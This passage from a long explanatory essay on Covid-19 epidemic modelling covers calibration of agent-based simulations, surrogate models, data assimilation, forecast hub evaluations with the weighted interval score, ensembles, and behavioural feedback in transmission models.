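On average the inputs varied by about 20% around their mean. Deaths varied by 61% in the stricter scenario and 39% in the looser one, so the program amplified the uncertainty about threefold in the first and twofold in the second. The latent period, the effect of distancing on contacts, and the delay before people with symptoms isolated together explained about half of the variation in deaths in the stricter scenario and two thirds in the looser one. The inputs that control the map and the network of places had comparatively little influence.

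The plain SIR model also amplifies changes in its inputs. Raising R0 from 1.1 to 1.2, a 9% increase, raises the final size from 18% to 31% of the population, a 78% increase. Suppression keeps an epidemic close to this sensitive region. The map's weak influence is a bigger problem for supporters of detail, but that finding covers only national deaths. The team also varied the map's settings but never removed the map, so the result doesn't show that a model could leave out geography.

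Neither scenario matched the UK's recorded deaths, although the looser one came closer. In both, the simulated epidemic started too slowly, as Rice and colleagues had also found. The team had kept R0 and the intensive care thresholds fixed within each scenario, so its ranges left out some of the most important unknowns. Edeling and colleagues also stressed that Report 9 never claimed its settings would match deaths in the following months. The mismatch therefore shows that CovidSim needed calibration before anyone used it to forecast, which is a milder criticism than the press coverage of a "300%" error suggested.

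### Trial and error on a supercomputer

To calibrate a compartmental model, the modeller can often write down a likelihood, the probability of the observed data for given parameter values. Solving the equations takes a fraction of a second, so a computer can compare a very large number of parameter values. Gilbert and colleagues note that, for all but the simplest agent-based models, nobody can write down the likelihood. It would have to include every possible history of who infected whom.

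Approximate Bayesian computation fits a model by trial and error instead of calculating a likelihood. The modeller supplies the observed data, a plausible range for each parameter, and a rule for how closely the simulation must match the data. The program repeatedly draws parameter values from the ranges, runs the simulation, and keeps the values if the output is close enough. The more the accepted sets of values differ, the less the data constrain the parameters. Newer versions work in rounds and concentrate later draws near values that did well in earlier rounds.

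The best documented example is CityCOVID, a simulation of Chicago with 2.7 million agents and 1.2 million places, which supported city and state health officials in 2020. The CityCOVID team fitted it to occupied hospital beds and deaths from March to June 2020, because there was too little testing to rely on case counts. Even after the team narrowed the parameters to the nine that mattered most, the calibration took just over 32,000 runs and 420,000 core-hours on a supercomputer, equivalent to 48 years on a single processor core (Robertson, Safta and colleagues, 2024, *Bayesian calibration of stochastic agent based model via random forest*).

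Besides the computing it takes, the method has another weakness, which is that someone must decide what counts as a match. A strict rule rejects nearly every run, and a loose one accepts wrong parameter values. The CityCOVID team also compared the data with the average of several runs for each parameter set. In *Staying on Track*, Fadikar, Stevens and colleagues (2025) plot 30 runs for each of ten accepted sets. The averages follow Chicago's deaths and hospital numbers well, but many individual runs are far off.

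The average over many runs is least reliable when some outbreaks die out and others take off. Fadikar and colleagues simulated 2,000 agents on a grid, starting with one infected agent. Outbreaks split this way at a transmission probability of 0.068 per contact, but all the runs looked similar at 0.25.

Their remedy is to treat the random seed, the number that determines all of a run's random draws, as one more input. The program searches for combinations of parameter values and seed that produce a run matching the data. In their tests, which included an agent-based model of Covid-19, this found matching runs faster than searching over parameters alone. The modeller can also continue a matching run when new data arrive. But that run is only one possible history of the epidemic. Another seed might match the deaths up to June equally well, yet infect different people and lead to a different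 course in July.

### Fast copies of slow simulations

A surrogate model, which is a fast approximation of a slow simulation, eliminates most of the waiting. The modeller runs the simulation for a sample of parameter values and trains the surrogate on the results. The surrogate can then replace the simulation in standard statistical methods that need many thousands of evaluations.

Robertson and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to reproduce CityCOVID's hospital and death curves. They report a better fit than the original calibration with less computing. But their training data took 35,000 runs (700 parameter sets with 50 random seeds each), slightly more than the original calibration used, and they relied on that calibration to choose which parameter ranges to sample. The method saves computing later, when the modeller calibrates again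 within the same ranges.

To make the problem manageable, the team reduced the nine parameters to four. One of the four, the chance that an agent takes protective measures, explained only about 1% of the variation in the output, partly because the team had already limited it to between 41% and 49%. City-wide deaths and hospital numbers are therefore almost no help in estimating that chance.

Another common surrogate is the Gaussian process, which predicts the result of a new run from earlier runs with similar inputs and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. *Advancing calibration for stochastic agent-based models in epidemiology with Stein variational inference* (2025) applies one to CityCOVID and notes that every prediction uses the entire set of training runs, so predictions get slower as the set grows. All surrogates are also limited to the conditions in their training runs, so if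 a mayor proposes a new kind of restriction, modellers have to go back to the slow simulation.

Some of the newest surrogates are themselves compartmental models. In *ABM-UDE*, Murgai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network to set the contact rate from day to day in an SEIR-type model with seven compartments. They trained it on the averaged output of ExaEpi, an agent-based simulator for supercomputers. A forecast of about 90 days takes 20 to 35 seconds on a laptop, while the agent-based run takes about 100 CPU-hours. The best version's error was about a fifth of the simplest version's, and 94% of its daily values fell within the middle 80% of the ExaEpi runs.

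The comparison of speeds overstates the gap a little, because a supercomputer can divide 100 CPU-hours among many processors. Murgai and colleagues cite Loimos, a simulator that ran 200 days of an outbreak among 35 million Californians in 42 seconds. It needed 4,096 processor cores, which few county health departments have.

The test of accuracy was also easy. It used one scenario in a single region where everyone mixes, and SEIR equations should follow a large agent-based simulation closely under those conditions. The two most accurate versions also contain a term that keeps pulling the equations towards ExaEpi's own output, which a planner would not have for a policy that nobody has simulated. It is still unclear whether equations with a learned contact rate can replace a simulation with households and schools.

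### Correcting the simulation as data arrive

Weather forecasters keep correcting their models with new observations, a practice called data assimilation. In *Inference in epidemiological agent-based models using ensemble-based data assimilation*, Cocucci, Pulido and colleagues (2022) applied it to an agent-based model, using daily Covid-19 reports from the city of Buenos Aires.

Their method, the ensemble Kalman filter, runs many copies of the simulation with different parameter values. When each day's counts arrive, the filter moves every copy towards them. It also adjusts unobserved quantities, using their correlation with the observed ones across the copies. If the copies with a high transmission rate have too many deaths, for example, the filter lowers the transmission rate. It produces a running estimate of the parameters and of how many people are in each disease state.

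The filter assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which is a poor description when some copies of the epidemic have died out and others have taken off. Particle filters avoid this assumption by weighting each copy by how well it fits the data, but in a model with many unknowns nearly all the weight soon ends up on a few copies.

A second difficulty is specific to agent-based models. Suppose the filter estimates that the city has 500 more infected people than the simulation does. The program must infect 500 more agents, and it could choose them in an enormous number of ways. Cocucci and colleagues tried two ways of choosing them at random. The totals then agree with the data, but which households have the virus remains a guess.

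Liang, Hauck and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Based Generative Data Assimilation for Integrating Aggregated Surveillance Data into Agent-Based Models*, developed a filter that does not assume a bell curve. They tested it on 4,000 simulated agents on a grid of 100 blocks, where each block had its own unknown transmission and recovery rates. The filter received noisy counts from every block for 30 time steps, then made predictions without further data. When it corrected only the numbers of infected and recovered agents, the predictions became inaccurate soon after the data stopped. When it also corrected the 200 unknown rates, the totals for the whole grid stayed accurate for another 70 steps, though the predicted locations of infections drifted away from the true ones.

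The test favoured the filter because the data came from the same model that the filter was calibrating and included the number of recovered people in every block, which a real health department would hardly ever know.

### Simulations with slopes

Calibration would be faster if the computer could work out which way to change each parameter. To train a neural network, a program calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. This method fails in an ordinary agent-based model because each agent is either infected or not, so a tiny change in the transmission rate usually changes nothing.

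Differentiable agent-based models replace these yes-or-no steps with smooth approximations. The modeller supplies the observed data and starting values, and the program returns a set of parameters that fits well. A better set may exist, because the search improves the fit through small changes and can stop when no small change improves it further. The method also doesn't by itself show which other sets would fit as well.

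*Differentiable Agent-based Epidemiology* (Chopra, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) introduced GradABM, which simulates a million people within seconds on ordinary hardware. It can be combined with neural networks that estimate its parameters from other data, such as people's movements. *DEpiABS* (Gao, Li and An, 2026) left out the neural networks and made the agents more detailed. They have salaries and bills, need to shop, and must decide each day whether to stay at home. The paper compared its model with three versions of GradABM on Covid-19 deaths in ten Massachusetts counties and on flu-like illness. The table gives the sum of the forecast errors, ignoring their sign, divided by the sum of the true values. The last row follows from that definition.

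| | Covid-19 deaths | Flu-like illness |
|---|---|---|
| GradABM without extra data | 2.39 | 0.88 |
| GradABM with extra data on each region | 1.15 | 0.50 |
| GradABM with extra data from all regions together | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| DEpiABS | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Forecasting zero every time | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By this measure, the best model of Covid-19 deaths was only slightly better than a forecast of zero deaths. Its lead over GradABM was much smaller than the standard deviation across GradABM's runs, which was 0.18. The flu forecasts were much better, although the best version of GradABM did better than DEpiABS on two other measures of error.

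DEpiABS produced these forecasts with just 500 agents. Gao and colleagues scale the results up to a county by shifting and stretching the simulated curve until its average and spread match those of the real data. This takes little computation, but the agents determine only the shape of the curve, while the size of the epidemic comes from the data. To estimate how many deaths a policy would prevent, a health department would need the simulation to get the size right too.

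### Testing the calibration itself

Modellers usually check a calibration by plotting the fitted model against the data. Horii, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration verification for stochastic agent-based disease spread models*, show how a faulty method can pass this check. They chose parameter values, ran a small agent-based model with them, and gave only the output to the calibration method. They then ranked the true value among the estimates the method returned, and repeated this many times. If the method is sound, the true value is equally likely to have any rank, from lowest to highest.

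Horii and colleagues used two methods to fit only one or two parameters. The first, which estimated a likelihood from a set of training runs, did well in the usual comparison of curves, but the true parameter values did not fall evenly among its estimates. The second, approximate Bayesian computation, largely avoided this problem. Passing the usual check is therefore not a good reason to trust a fit of nine parameters.

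Their test also misses some problems. A method that ignores the data and returns the original range of guesses would pass it. So would a sound method applied to a bad model, because the model generates the test data.

### The case for leaving things out

Jahedi and Yorke conclude from difficulties of this kind that advisers should often use a model with a single parameter. In theirs, the contact rate β is the number of people one case would infect in a week if everyone were susceptible. The share of the population that is infectious next week is

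susceptible share × [1 − exp(−β × infectious share)]

They answer further questions with what they call satellite equations, which use the model's output without changing it. Suppose someone leaves home only for lunch with a different person each week, and has a 50% chance of infection at each lunch where the companion is infectious. If two thirds of the population catch the virus during the epidemic, this person's risk of catching it is 1 − exp(−0.5 × 2/3), or 28%.

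Their argument against detail is that uncertainties multiply. An infected person may infect a housemate, who takes a crowded bus on which some passengers are going to a football match. A modeller who includes this chain must estimate the risk to the housemate, the number infected on the bus, the share of them who go to the match, and the number each infects there. If each of these four figures could be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of 16. The modeller then adjusts the estimates until the whole epidemic grows at the observed rate, which is the only thing the data had established. Two teams using the same program can reach different predictions this way, and a minister has no way to choose between them.

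A simple model can also show what a complicated forecast assumes. Jahedi and Yorke took four forecasts of deaths in New York City from spring 2020 and calculated how many infectious people per 100 susceptible ones their model had to start with to reproduce each forecast. The number was between 6 and 14 for three of them, but 161 for the forecast by IHME, whose early model fitted a curve to deaths. The IHME forecast therefore implied that either almost the whole city had already caught the virus or contacts were about to fall nearly to zero, and neither was plausible.

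The reply to Jahedi and Yorke is that leaving a process out of a model also sets a value for it, usually zero. They write that living with an infectious person raises the risk of infection, but they leave this out because they don't know by how much. With β = 2 and 1% of the population infectious, their model gives everybody a 2% risk that week, including a patient's spouse. Covasim's default risk of 5% a day gives the spouse a 30% risk over the same week. The spouse's true risk may well be 15% or 45%, but it is certainly not as low as 2%.

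How much this matters depends on the question. A modeller who fits β to the growth in cases has already included infections at home in the average, so a forecast of total cases may lose little. To forecast the effect of household quarantine, the modeller has to take the size of that effect from another source, as with the plain SIR model. Jahedi and Yorke accept part of this point, writing that simple models are poor at assessing contact tracing and do not replace agent-based ones.

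Edeling's study suggests a practical way to decide what to include, which is to vary a doubtful value over its plausible range and see how much the result changes. In CovidSim, the estimate of national deaths barely depended on the spatial settings, so better maps would not have improved it much. It depended strongly on how much distancing reduced contacts and how soon people with symptoms isolated, and no contact survey from before 2020 could supply either number. Gilbert and colleagues recommend following a fixed group of people throughout an epidemic to record where they go, who is near them and how they respond to the rules. They want the preparations to start before the next pandemic.

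## Which kind of model forecast Covid-19 better?

Neither agent-based nor compartmental models consistently forecast Covid-19 better. In the fairest tests, which covered the next one to four weeks, both kinds produced good and bad forecasts. Few agent-based models took part, and their most impressive success depended partly on the modellers correctly expecting new restrictions.

### What makes a test fair

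Anyone who tests a model on a past epidemic already knows how it went. Rice and colleagues showed that CovidSim would have forecast Britain's first wave well, but only with an R0 they chose after seeing the deaths. The published forecasts of differentiable agent-based models, such as DEpiABS, were also made after the events. Even a researcher who hides the later data from the model knows which measures governments took and which early figures turned out to be wrong.

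Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, avoided this by collecting forecasts before the outcomes existed. They ran a forecast hub, a public repository where independent teams upload predictions in a common format. Each week the teams used data up to Monday and had until Tuesday afternoon to predict cases and deaths for the next four weeks. On 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts, the organisers registered a protocol fixing the scoring rules. A team that missed a week received the worst score of any other team for that week, so nobody could gain by skipping weeks that looked hard. The organisers left out the average score of any team that missed more than a third of the weeks.

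The teams forecast reported cases and deaths, not infections. On 24 November, Poland added 22,000 forgotten cases from earlier weeks to its records. Two Polish teams allowed for this and the others did not. A model could therefore describe the epidemic correctly and still get the reported figures wrong.

### The weighted interval score

The hubs asked forecasters for ranges, such as one that should contain the outcome 95% of the time, because a single number like "100 deaths next week" doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. They graded the ranges with the weighted interval score, a measure of error in which lower is better.

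The calculation starts with each range separately. For a range from l to u that should miss the outcome with probability α,

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance between the outcome and the range)

The score penalizes wide ranges because they are vague. If the outcome falls outside the range, it adds a penalty in proportion to the size of the miss. This penalty is steeper when the forecaster claimed to be more certain. For a 50% range, it is 4 points for each death by which the range missed, and for a 95% range it is 40.

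The weighted interval score combines K such ranges with the median forecast m. If y is the outcome,

WIS = [|y − m| + α₁ × IS₁ + α₂ × IS₂ + … ] / (2K + 1)

where IS₁ is the interval score of the first range, and so on. The hubs used 11 ranges, but two are enough to show how it works. Suppose two forecasters both expect 100 deaths. The cautious one gives a 50% range of 80 to 120 and a 95% range of 45 to 155. The confident one gives 95 to 105 and 85 to 115.

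If 130 people die, the cautious forecaster's median is off by 30. The 50% range is 40 wide and misses by 10, so its interval score is 40 + 4 × 10 = 80. The 95% range is 110 wide and contains the outcome, so its score is 110. The total is (30 + 0.5 × 80 + 0.05 × 110)/5 = 15.1.

| Actual deaths | Cautious forecaster | Confident forecaster | "100 deaths", no range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
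| 130 | 15.1 | 23.3 | 30 |

A forecaster who gives narrow ranges scores better when the median is nearly right and worse when it is not. Over many weeks, forecasters get the best average score by giving the ranges they believe in. A single-number forecast is scored by the size of its error, so it can be compared with forecasts that give ranges.

The score is measured in deaths or cases, so big waves dominate the average. A 10% error adds a penalty of 10 points when 100 people die and 100 points when 1,000 die. Some analysts therefore take logarithms before scoring, which makes equal percentage errors count about equally. Bosse (2024) found that doing so changed the ranking of forecasters in the European hub.

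### Germany and Poland

The first German and Polish study covered ten weeks from October to December 2020, when the second wave was rising and both governments kept changing the rules. Thirteen teams contributed 14 sets of forecasts, six from compartmental models and two from agent-based models. Most of the rest came from growth-rate models, which mainly project the recent pace of growth forward.

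Both agent-based models were Polish and forecast only Poland. MOCOS, from Wrocław, builds its population from census data and simulates testing, contact tracing and quarantine. ICM, from the University of Warsaw, assigns its agents to places on a map and moves them between cities. A follow-up study, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022), covered another twelve weeks of forecasts from January to March 2021. The table gives average weighted interval scores for Poland from each study. An asterisk means that missing weeks were filled in with the worst score.

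| | Type | Deaths one week ahead, autumn 2020 | Cases two weeks ahead, early 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOCOS | Agent-based | 147 | 11,380 |
| ICM | Agent-based | 672* | 18,098* |
| DELPHI | Compartmental | 329* | 33,033* |
| MIMUW | Compartmental | too few forecasts | 15,347 |
| LANL | Growth rate | 175* | 15,240 |
| EpiNow2 | Growth rate | 261 | 22,098 |
| EpiExpert | Human judgement | 176 | 17,408 |
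| Median of the models | Ensemble | 148 | 16,241 |
| Last week's number repeated | Baseline | 275 | 22,709 |

In autumn 2020, one agent-based model had the best score for forecasting Polish deaths a week ahead among the teams that gave ranges, and the other, from the ICM team, had the worst, at 672. ICM submitted eight forecasts out of ten, but the scores filled in for the two missing weeks explain only part of its result. For its eight forecasts to have averaged as well as the baseline's 275, the two filled-in scores would have had to be about 2,260 each, and the next worst model averaged only 484. ICM's ranges were also much too narrow. Its 95% range contained the actual number of deaths in only three of the eight weeks.

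MOCOS was weaker at forecasting Polish cases a week ahead. It scored 9,124, slightly worse than the ensemble's 8,862 and clearly worse than the 7,041 of EpiNow2, a growth-rate model. Its 95% range contained the actual number of cases in only five weeks out of ten.

Compartmental models varied just as much. For German cases one week ahead, Epi1Ger, a fairly simple extension of SEIR, had the best score, 5,709. DELPHI, a modified SEIR model from MIT, scored 29,004, although that includes two filled-in weeks. A forecast that repeated the previous week's number scored 12,998. Bracher and colleagues compared the categories of model and found no clear sign that any category did better, though they noted that ten weeks is a short time.

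Including age would have helped models forecast deaths in Germany. In late November and December, total cases were roughly level, so many models projected that deaths would level off too. But cases were still rising among the oldest people, who are the most likely to die, and deaths kept climbing. Most of the models left out age. A compartmental model can include age groups, so this is an argument for more detail but not necessarily for agent-based models.

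### The Polish peak

The best evidence for agent-based models comes from the follow-up study. Polish cases rose through March 2021 and peaked in the week ending 3 April. Shortly before the peak, most models and the ensemble projected a continued rise, but the agent-based models MOCOS and ICM projected a fall. Bracher and colleagues attribute much of the two models' good performance at longer horizons to this one success.

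The two teams explained afterwards that they had expected the government to tighten restrictions, as it did on 27 March, and had allowed for a possible seasonal effect. They relied heavily on the effects of earlier restrictions in Poland. They could represent the new closures naturally with simulated individuals, but a team with an SEIR model could have lowered its transmission rate on the same date if it had made the same guess. The result therefore shows the value of knowing the country well, but it's hard to tell how much the agents added. At one week ahead, where the restrictions had less time to matter, MIMUW, an SEIR model, had the best score for Polish cases, with 4,028 compared with 4,978 for MOCOS.

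Correctly predicting a single turning point is also weak evidence that a model forecasts well. A model that constantly predicts a change of direction will eventually be right, and it will look good to anyone who checks only the turning points. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. For example, one of the growth-rate models was the first to project the German upturn of February 2021, but during the preceding decline it had also projected upturns that did not happen.

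That upturn came from the Alpha variant, and it shows how a model can predict a turning point without simulating individuals. Suppose a country has 40,000 weekly cases of the old virus, falling by 20% a week, and 10,000 of a new variant, rising by 30% a week. The total falls from 50,000 to 45,000 and then 42,500, barely changes the next week, and then rises to 44,900. Someone who tracks the two variants separately can predict the upturn, which extrapolating the early totals would miss. When one compartmental team added the variant to its model on 1 March, its forecast for Germany went from the most optimistic in the hub to the most pessimistic. Before that date, no team forecasting Germany had explicitly included the variant, partly because few laboratories were sequencing samples.

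### The European hub

In spring 2021 the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched a larger hub for 32 countries, which provided the data for the most thorough comparison of model types so far. In *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy*, Sherratt, Grah and colleagues (2025) analysed 181,851 predictions that 47 models made between March 2021 and March 2023. They classified the models as agent-based, mechanistic, semi-mechanistic, statistical or other. Compartmental models are classed as mechanistic, and semi-mechanistic models combine some epidemic theory with statistical trends.

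On simple averages, some classes scored better than others. But the teams had chosen which countries to forecast and when, and some countries and periods were much easier to forecast than others. A model that forecast only quiet weeks in one country would look better than an equally good model that forecast every country throughout the Omicron wave. Sherratt and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to estimate how the score depended on the country, the date, the trend in the epidemic and the number of weeks ahead, while allowing for differences in skill between individual forecasting models. After this adjustment, they found little systematic difference between the classes.

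An earlier abstract by Sherratt and colleagues reported that statistical models forecast deaths slightly better, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely. An even earlier draft, *Relating forecast performance to methodology*, covered only deaths and found that mechanistic models varied the most. Some beat the hub's ensemble, and others scored up to three times worse.

The evidence is weaker than the total of 181,851 predictions suggests. Thousands of forecasts from one model show precisely how well that model forecasts, but it is still only one example of its class. Sherratt and colleagues list the small number of independent models as a limitation, which matters most for the agent-based class. "Little systematic difference" therefore means that nobody has found a large advantage for either kind of model, but it doesn't show that they are equally good.

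They also found that models built for a single country did slightly better than models applied to many, though they called this a weak signal. In the earliest draft, an analysis that did not adjust for each model's own skill gave a p-value of 0.02 for this difference with weeks of anomalous data included and 0.39 without them. If the effect is real, it may help explain the Polish results, because MOCOS and ICM were both local models that their teams had carefully adapted to Poland.

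### Combining the models

Averaging the forecasts of several models has worked more reliably than picking one model. If one forecast is 20% too high and another is 10% too low, their average is 5% too high. Most forecasting hubs came to prefer the median, which a single extreme forecast hardly changes.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub ran from spring 2020 to autumn 2023. In its main evaluation, published in 2022, Cramer, Ray and colleagues found that the hub's ensemble predicted deaths more accurately over the whole study period than any of the models that went into it. In the European hub's first year, the ensemble did better than 83% of the models' forecasts of cases and 91% of their forecasts of deaths, according to *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*. In autumn 2020, the German and Polish ensemble did only about as well as the better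 individual models.

Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance*, found that ensembles of mixed model types did no better than ensembles of one type, although different methods might be expected to make different mistakes. They used forecasts for five European countries and built ensembles from every eligible combination of the available models. Accuracy improved as they added models, but most of the gain came from the first three or four. Each single-type ensemble was mechanistic, semi-mechanistic or statistical, so the test gives no information about purely agent-based ones.

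Becker and colleagues also tried using only the models that had done best in the previous four weeks. This rarely helped much, probably because a model that does well one month often does badly the next. They recommend taking the plain median of about four to six models. A health department may therefore gain more from adding a second team with an ordinary model than from making its first team's model more elaborate.

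### How far ahead?

The ensembles could forecast deaths several weeks ahead, but not cases. Across the German and Polish studies, the ensemble's ranges for deaths contained the actual numbers about as often as they should, even four weeks ahead. For cases four weeks ahead, the 95% range contained the actual number in only 13 of 19 weeks in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland. Three and four weeks ahead, the ensemble's case forecasts were no better than repeating the last observed number. The US hub had the same problem and for a time stopped publishing ensemble forecasts of cases more than one week ahead.

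Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because most of the people who will die in the next few weeks have already caught the virus, and many of them are in the case counts. Cases three weeks from now depend on infections that have not happened yet, which depend on what people and governments do in the meantime. Hospital admissions are a compromise. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (2025) argues for them on the grounds that they come earlier than deaths and depend less than case counts on who gets tested.

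Bowie and Friston (2025), in *Dynamic causal models in infectious disease epidemiology*, are much more optimistic about long horizons. They report that their UK model's projections three, six and twelve months ahead came within 10% of the outcome both before highly transmissible variants appeared and towards the end of the epidemic. But they were assessing their own model, and they identified these phases in hindsight. In 2020 nobody could know when the first highly transmissible variant would appear, so a health minister could not have known when to stop trusting the projections.

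### People against models

The human forecasts in the table came from a web application in which experts and non-experts chose a median and a range for each number. The organisers averaged the answers. The averaged forecast scored 176 for Polish deaths in autumn 2020, better than most of the models. It did particularly well just after a change in trend, since people who read the news can allow for a new lockdown before it affects the case counts.

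*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises three studies that compared people with models directly, one on influenza in the United States and two on Covid-19. In all three, people tended to predict cases better than the models did, but in the two Covid-19 studies they predicted deaths worse than the ensemble of models. This fits the difference between the tasks, since predicting cases requires judging future behaviour, while predicting deaths mostly requires careful arithmetic with delays and fatality rates.

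Bosse found no strong advantage for self-declared experts in a similar British exercise, where the human forecasts were about as good as the hub's ensemble. A longer-range study of the UK's first year found that experts were more accurate than lay people, but both groups underestimated how bad the epidemic would be.

Modellers also use their judgement, however, when they decide that a lockdown is coming or that a parameter looks wrong, as the two Polish teams did. A model's good score is therefore partly due to the team that runs it, and the contest is not purely between people and machines.

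### Did forecasting fail?

In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, which first appeared in 2020, John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner blamed the failure on poor data, wrong assumptions, a lack of transparency and groupthink, among other things. One of their examples was a projection that more than 23,000 people would die within a month if the US state of Georgia reopened. Georgia reopened, and 896 people died. The usual defence, that the projection was a scenario and not a forecast, is weak here because the state did reopen, although people there may have stayed cautious after the rules changed.

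Nassim Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo replied that Ioannidis and colleagues were judging forecasts by the wrong standard. Most outbreaks stay small and a few kill millions, so in their view a single expected number is nearly useless, and governments should act on the worst plausible outcomes. That argument is sensible for deciding whether to take precautions when a new virus appears, but less helpful to a hospital manager who needs to know how many beds to staff next week.

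The hubs provide a more direct answer. They did what Ioannidis and colleagues had asked of forecasters, which was to give full ranges of probability and keep checking their models against results. The checks confirmed part of the criticism, because most individual models were overconfident and forecasts of cases soon became useless. But the ensembles' forecasts of deaths were accurate enough to use, and deaths fell within the forecast ranges about as often as they should have. "Failed" is a fair description of many single-model forecasts from spring 2020, including IHME's, but it is too sweeping for later forecasts. Health agencies evidently found the method worth keeping, as the European agency launched a successor hub for respiratory diseases in 2023. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) evaluates that hub.

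### Forecasting models written by AI

The 2025 Google paper *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* describes a system that uses a language model to write a program, scores the program on a test, and revises it repeatedly, keeping the changes that improve the score. For Covid-19 hospital admissions in the United States, the system produced 14 forecasting models with better weighted interval scores than the US hub's ensemble. Many were hybrids of methods that human teams had already submitted to the hub. The 14 models were mostly statistical and machine-learning models, some with simple epidemic equations added, rather than simulations of individuals.

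The comparison was retrospective, so the system could try many programs against past seasons, while the hub's teams had one chance each week. The result still suggests where short-term forecasting is heading. A search like this has to run a candidate program thousands of times, which is easy with a statistical model that runs in seconds but takes a great deal of computing time with an agent-based model like CityCOVID.

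### Good forecasts and good policy advice

How well a model forecasts next week's deaths is a poor guide to which model to use for policy advice. In the first German and Polish study, almost no model forecast cases more than a week or two ahead clearly better than the rule that next week will be like last week, yet that rule can't be used to choose between closing schools and closing restaurants.

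Bracher and colleagues note that some of the models in their study were first built to compare interventions. The teams running these models had fitted them to the whole epidemic so far, which can make a model slow to follow the latest few weeks of data. A simple extrapolation may then score better, even though it contains no households, schools or contact tracing.

Two models can even make identical forecasts and lead to opposite advice. The two SEIR models in the previous section had the same early case curve but different latent and infectious periods. Their forecasts would get the same weighted interval score every week as long as conditions stayed the same, but the lockdown would have made the epidemic shrink in only one of them.

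## Did the models of 2020 lack agents, or lack behaviour?

The models of 2020 mostly lacked behaviour. People see less of each other when deaths rise and go back to normal when deaths fall, and governments tighten and relax their rules in much the same way. Most models in 2020, both agent-based and compartmental, left this feedback out or took changes in contacts from outside data. One extra term in a compartmental model captures much of this feedback. Agents are more useful for studying who becomes cautious and who is able to, though modellers have rarely checked simulated decisions against real ones.

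### Behaviour imposed from outside

A modeller can impose behaviour from outside the model, for example by cutting transmission by 70% on the day a lockdown begins, or by scaling it every day by how much people's phones move. *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response* contrasts this approach with models in which behaviour depends on the simulated epidemic. Imposing behaviour works well for describing the past. To project the future, though, the modeller must guess what people will do, and the guess stays the same even if the simulated epidemic turns out far worse than expected.

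*A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024* (Bagaforo, Dupas and colleagues, 2026) covers 105 models, of which only 48 included behaviour in any form, mostly as an input from outside the model. Sixteen of the 48 used no data on behaviour, and most of these changed transmission on the dates when government measures began. All eight agent-based models included behaviour, compared with 25 of the 35 compartmental ones. But seven of the eight took it from contact surveys, which record whom people met but not why they stopped meeting others.

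Modellers had known for years about the missing feedback between disease and behaviour. In *Towards a Characterization of Behavior-Disease Models* (2011), Perra, Balcan and colleagues warned that models without it could do very well in mild epidemics but would be of limited use once knowledge of the disease changed how people lived. Yet according to *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19*, only one of the models that forecast Covid-19 deaths explicitly assumed that policy would change as the pandemic got worse.

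Leaving out behaviour predictably pushed forecasts upward. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* reports that SEIR and other transmission models tended to overestimate deaths, some of them substantially even within the first four weeks. In such models an epidemic can keep doubling, but real epidemics seldom grow exponentially for long, probably because people and governments react.

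### One extra term

The simplest way to include the reaction is to let the reproduction number fall as deaths rise:

R = R0/(1 + k × d)

Here d is the number of daily deaths per million people, and k measures how strongly the population responds to them. With k = 0.2, five daily deaths per million halve transmission.

Take R0 = 2.4. At 3 deaths per million a day, R is 2.4/1.6 = 1.5, so the epidemic grows. At 14 deaths, R is 2.4/3.8, or about 0.6, and it shrinks. In between is a level at which R equals one and deaths neither rise nor fall. Setting R to one gives

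d = (R0 − 1)/k = 1.4/0.2 = 7

so deaths settle near 7 per million a day. In the plain SIR model of the town from the first section, with 0.9% of infected people dying, they would peak at about 390.

The formula holds while most people are still susceptible, and they remain so for a long time. Seven deaths per million a day mean about 780 new infections per million a day, less than 0.1% of the population. As immunity builds, the susceptible share S/N multiplies R0, and daily deaths fall slowly to (R0 × S/N − 1)/k. After a year, about 22% of people have caught the virus and 4.3 per million still die each day. The epidemic has levelled off far below the herd immunity threshold of 58%, and it would take off again if people stopped being careful.

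A plateau this smooth requires people to react at once. Deaths follow infections by weeks, and the delay turns the plateau into waves. Suppose each case infects others after five days and deaths follow infections by twenty. By the time deaths reach 7 per million a day, new infections are roughly ten times their plateau rate. Deaths therefore overshoot, people become very cautious, and infections collapse. Deaths stay high for some weeks, so people remain cautious longer than they need to. When they relax, few are immune and the next wave begins. In most countries the first wave overshot by less, presumably because people also reacted to rising cases, news from abroad and government orders.

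Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, studied a more general version in an SEIR model. They divided daily deaths by a critical level and raised the result to a power, which sets how abruptly people respond. With a power of one, their equation is the one above. For an R0 of 3, a population of ten million and a critical level of 50 deaths a day, their formula puts the plateau at 100 deaths a day with a power of one, 71 with a power of two and 59 with a power of four. When they added an average hospital stay of 7 to 28 days before death, the model produced oscillations that were larger for longer stays.

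### What people actually did

Weitz and colleagues started from the observation that daily deaths generally fell much more slowly than they had risen in the 17 US states with enough deaths to analyse by June 2020. The curves for Minnesota and North Carolina were closest to a plateau, while those for Indiana and Maryland looked more like a peak.

Slow declines fit the feedback model, but Weitz and colleagues also tested its mechanism against Google's data on how much people moved. If fear of death drives behaviour, people should move least when deaths are highest. But in most of the states, mobility began to rise while deaths were still climbing. Washington followed the expected pattern, and New York came close.

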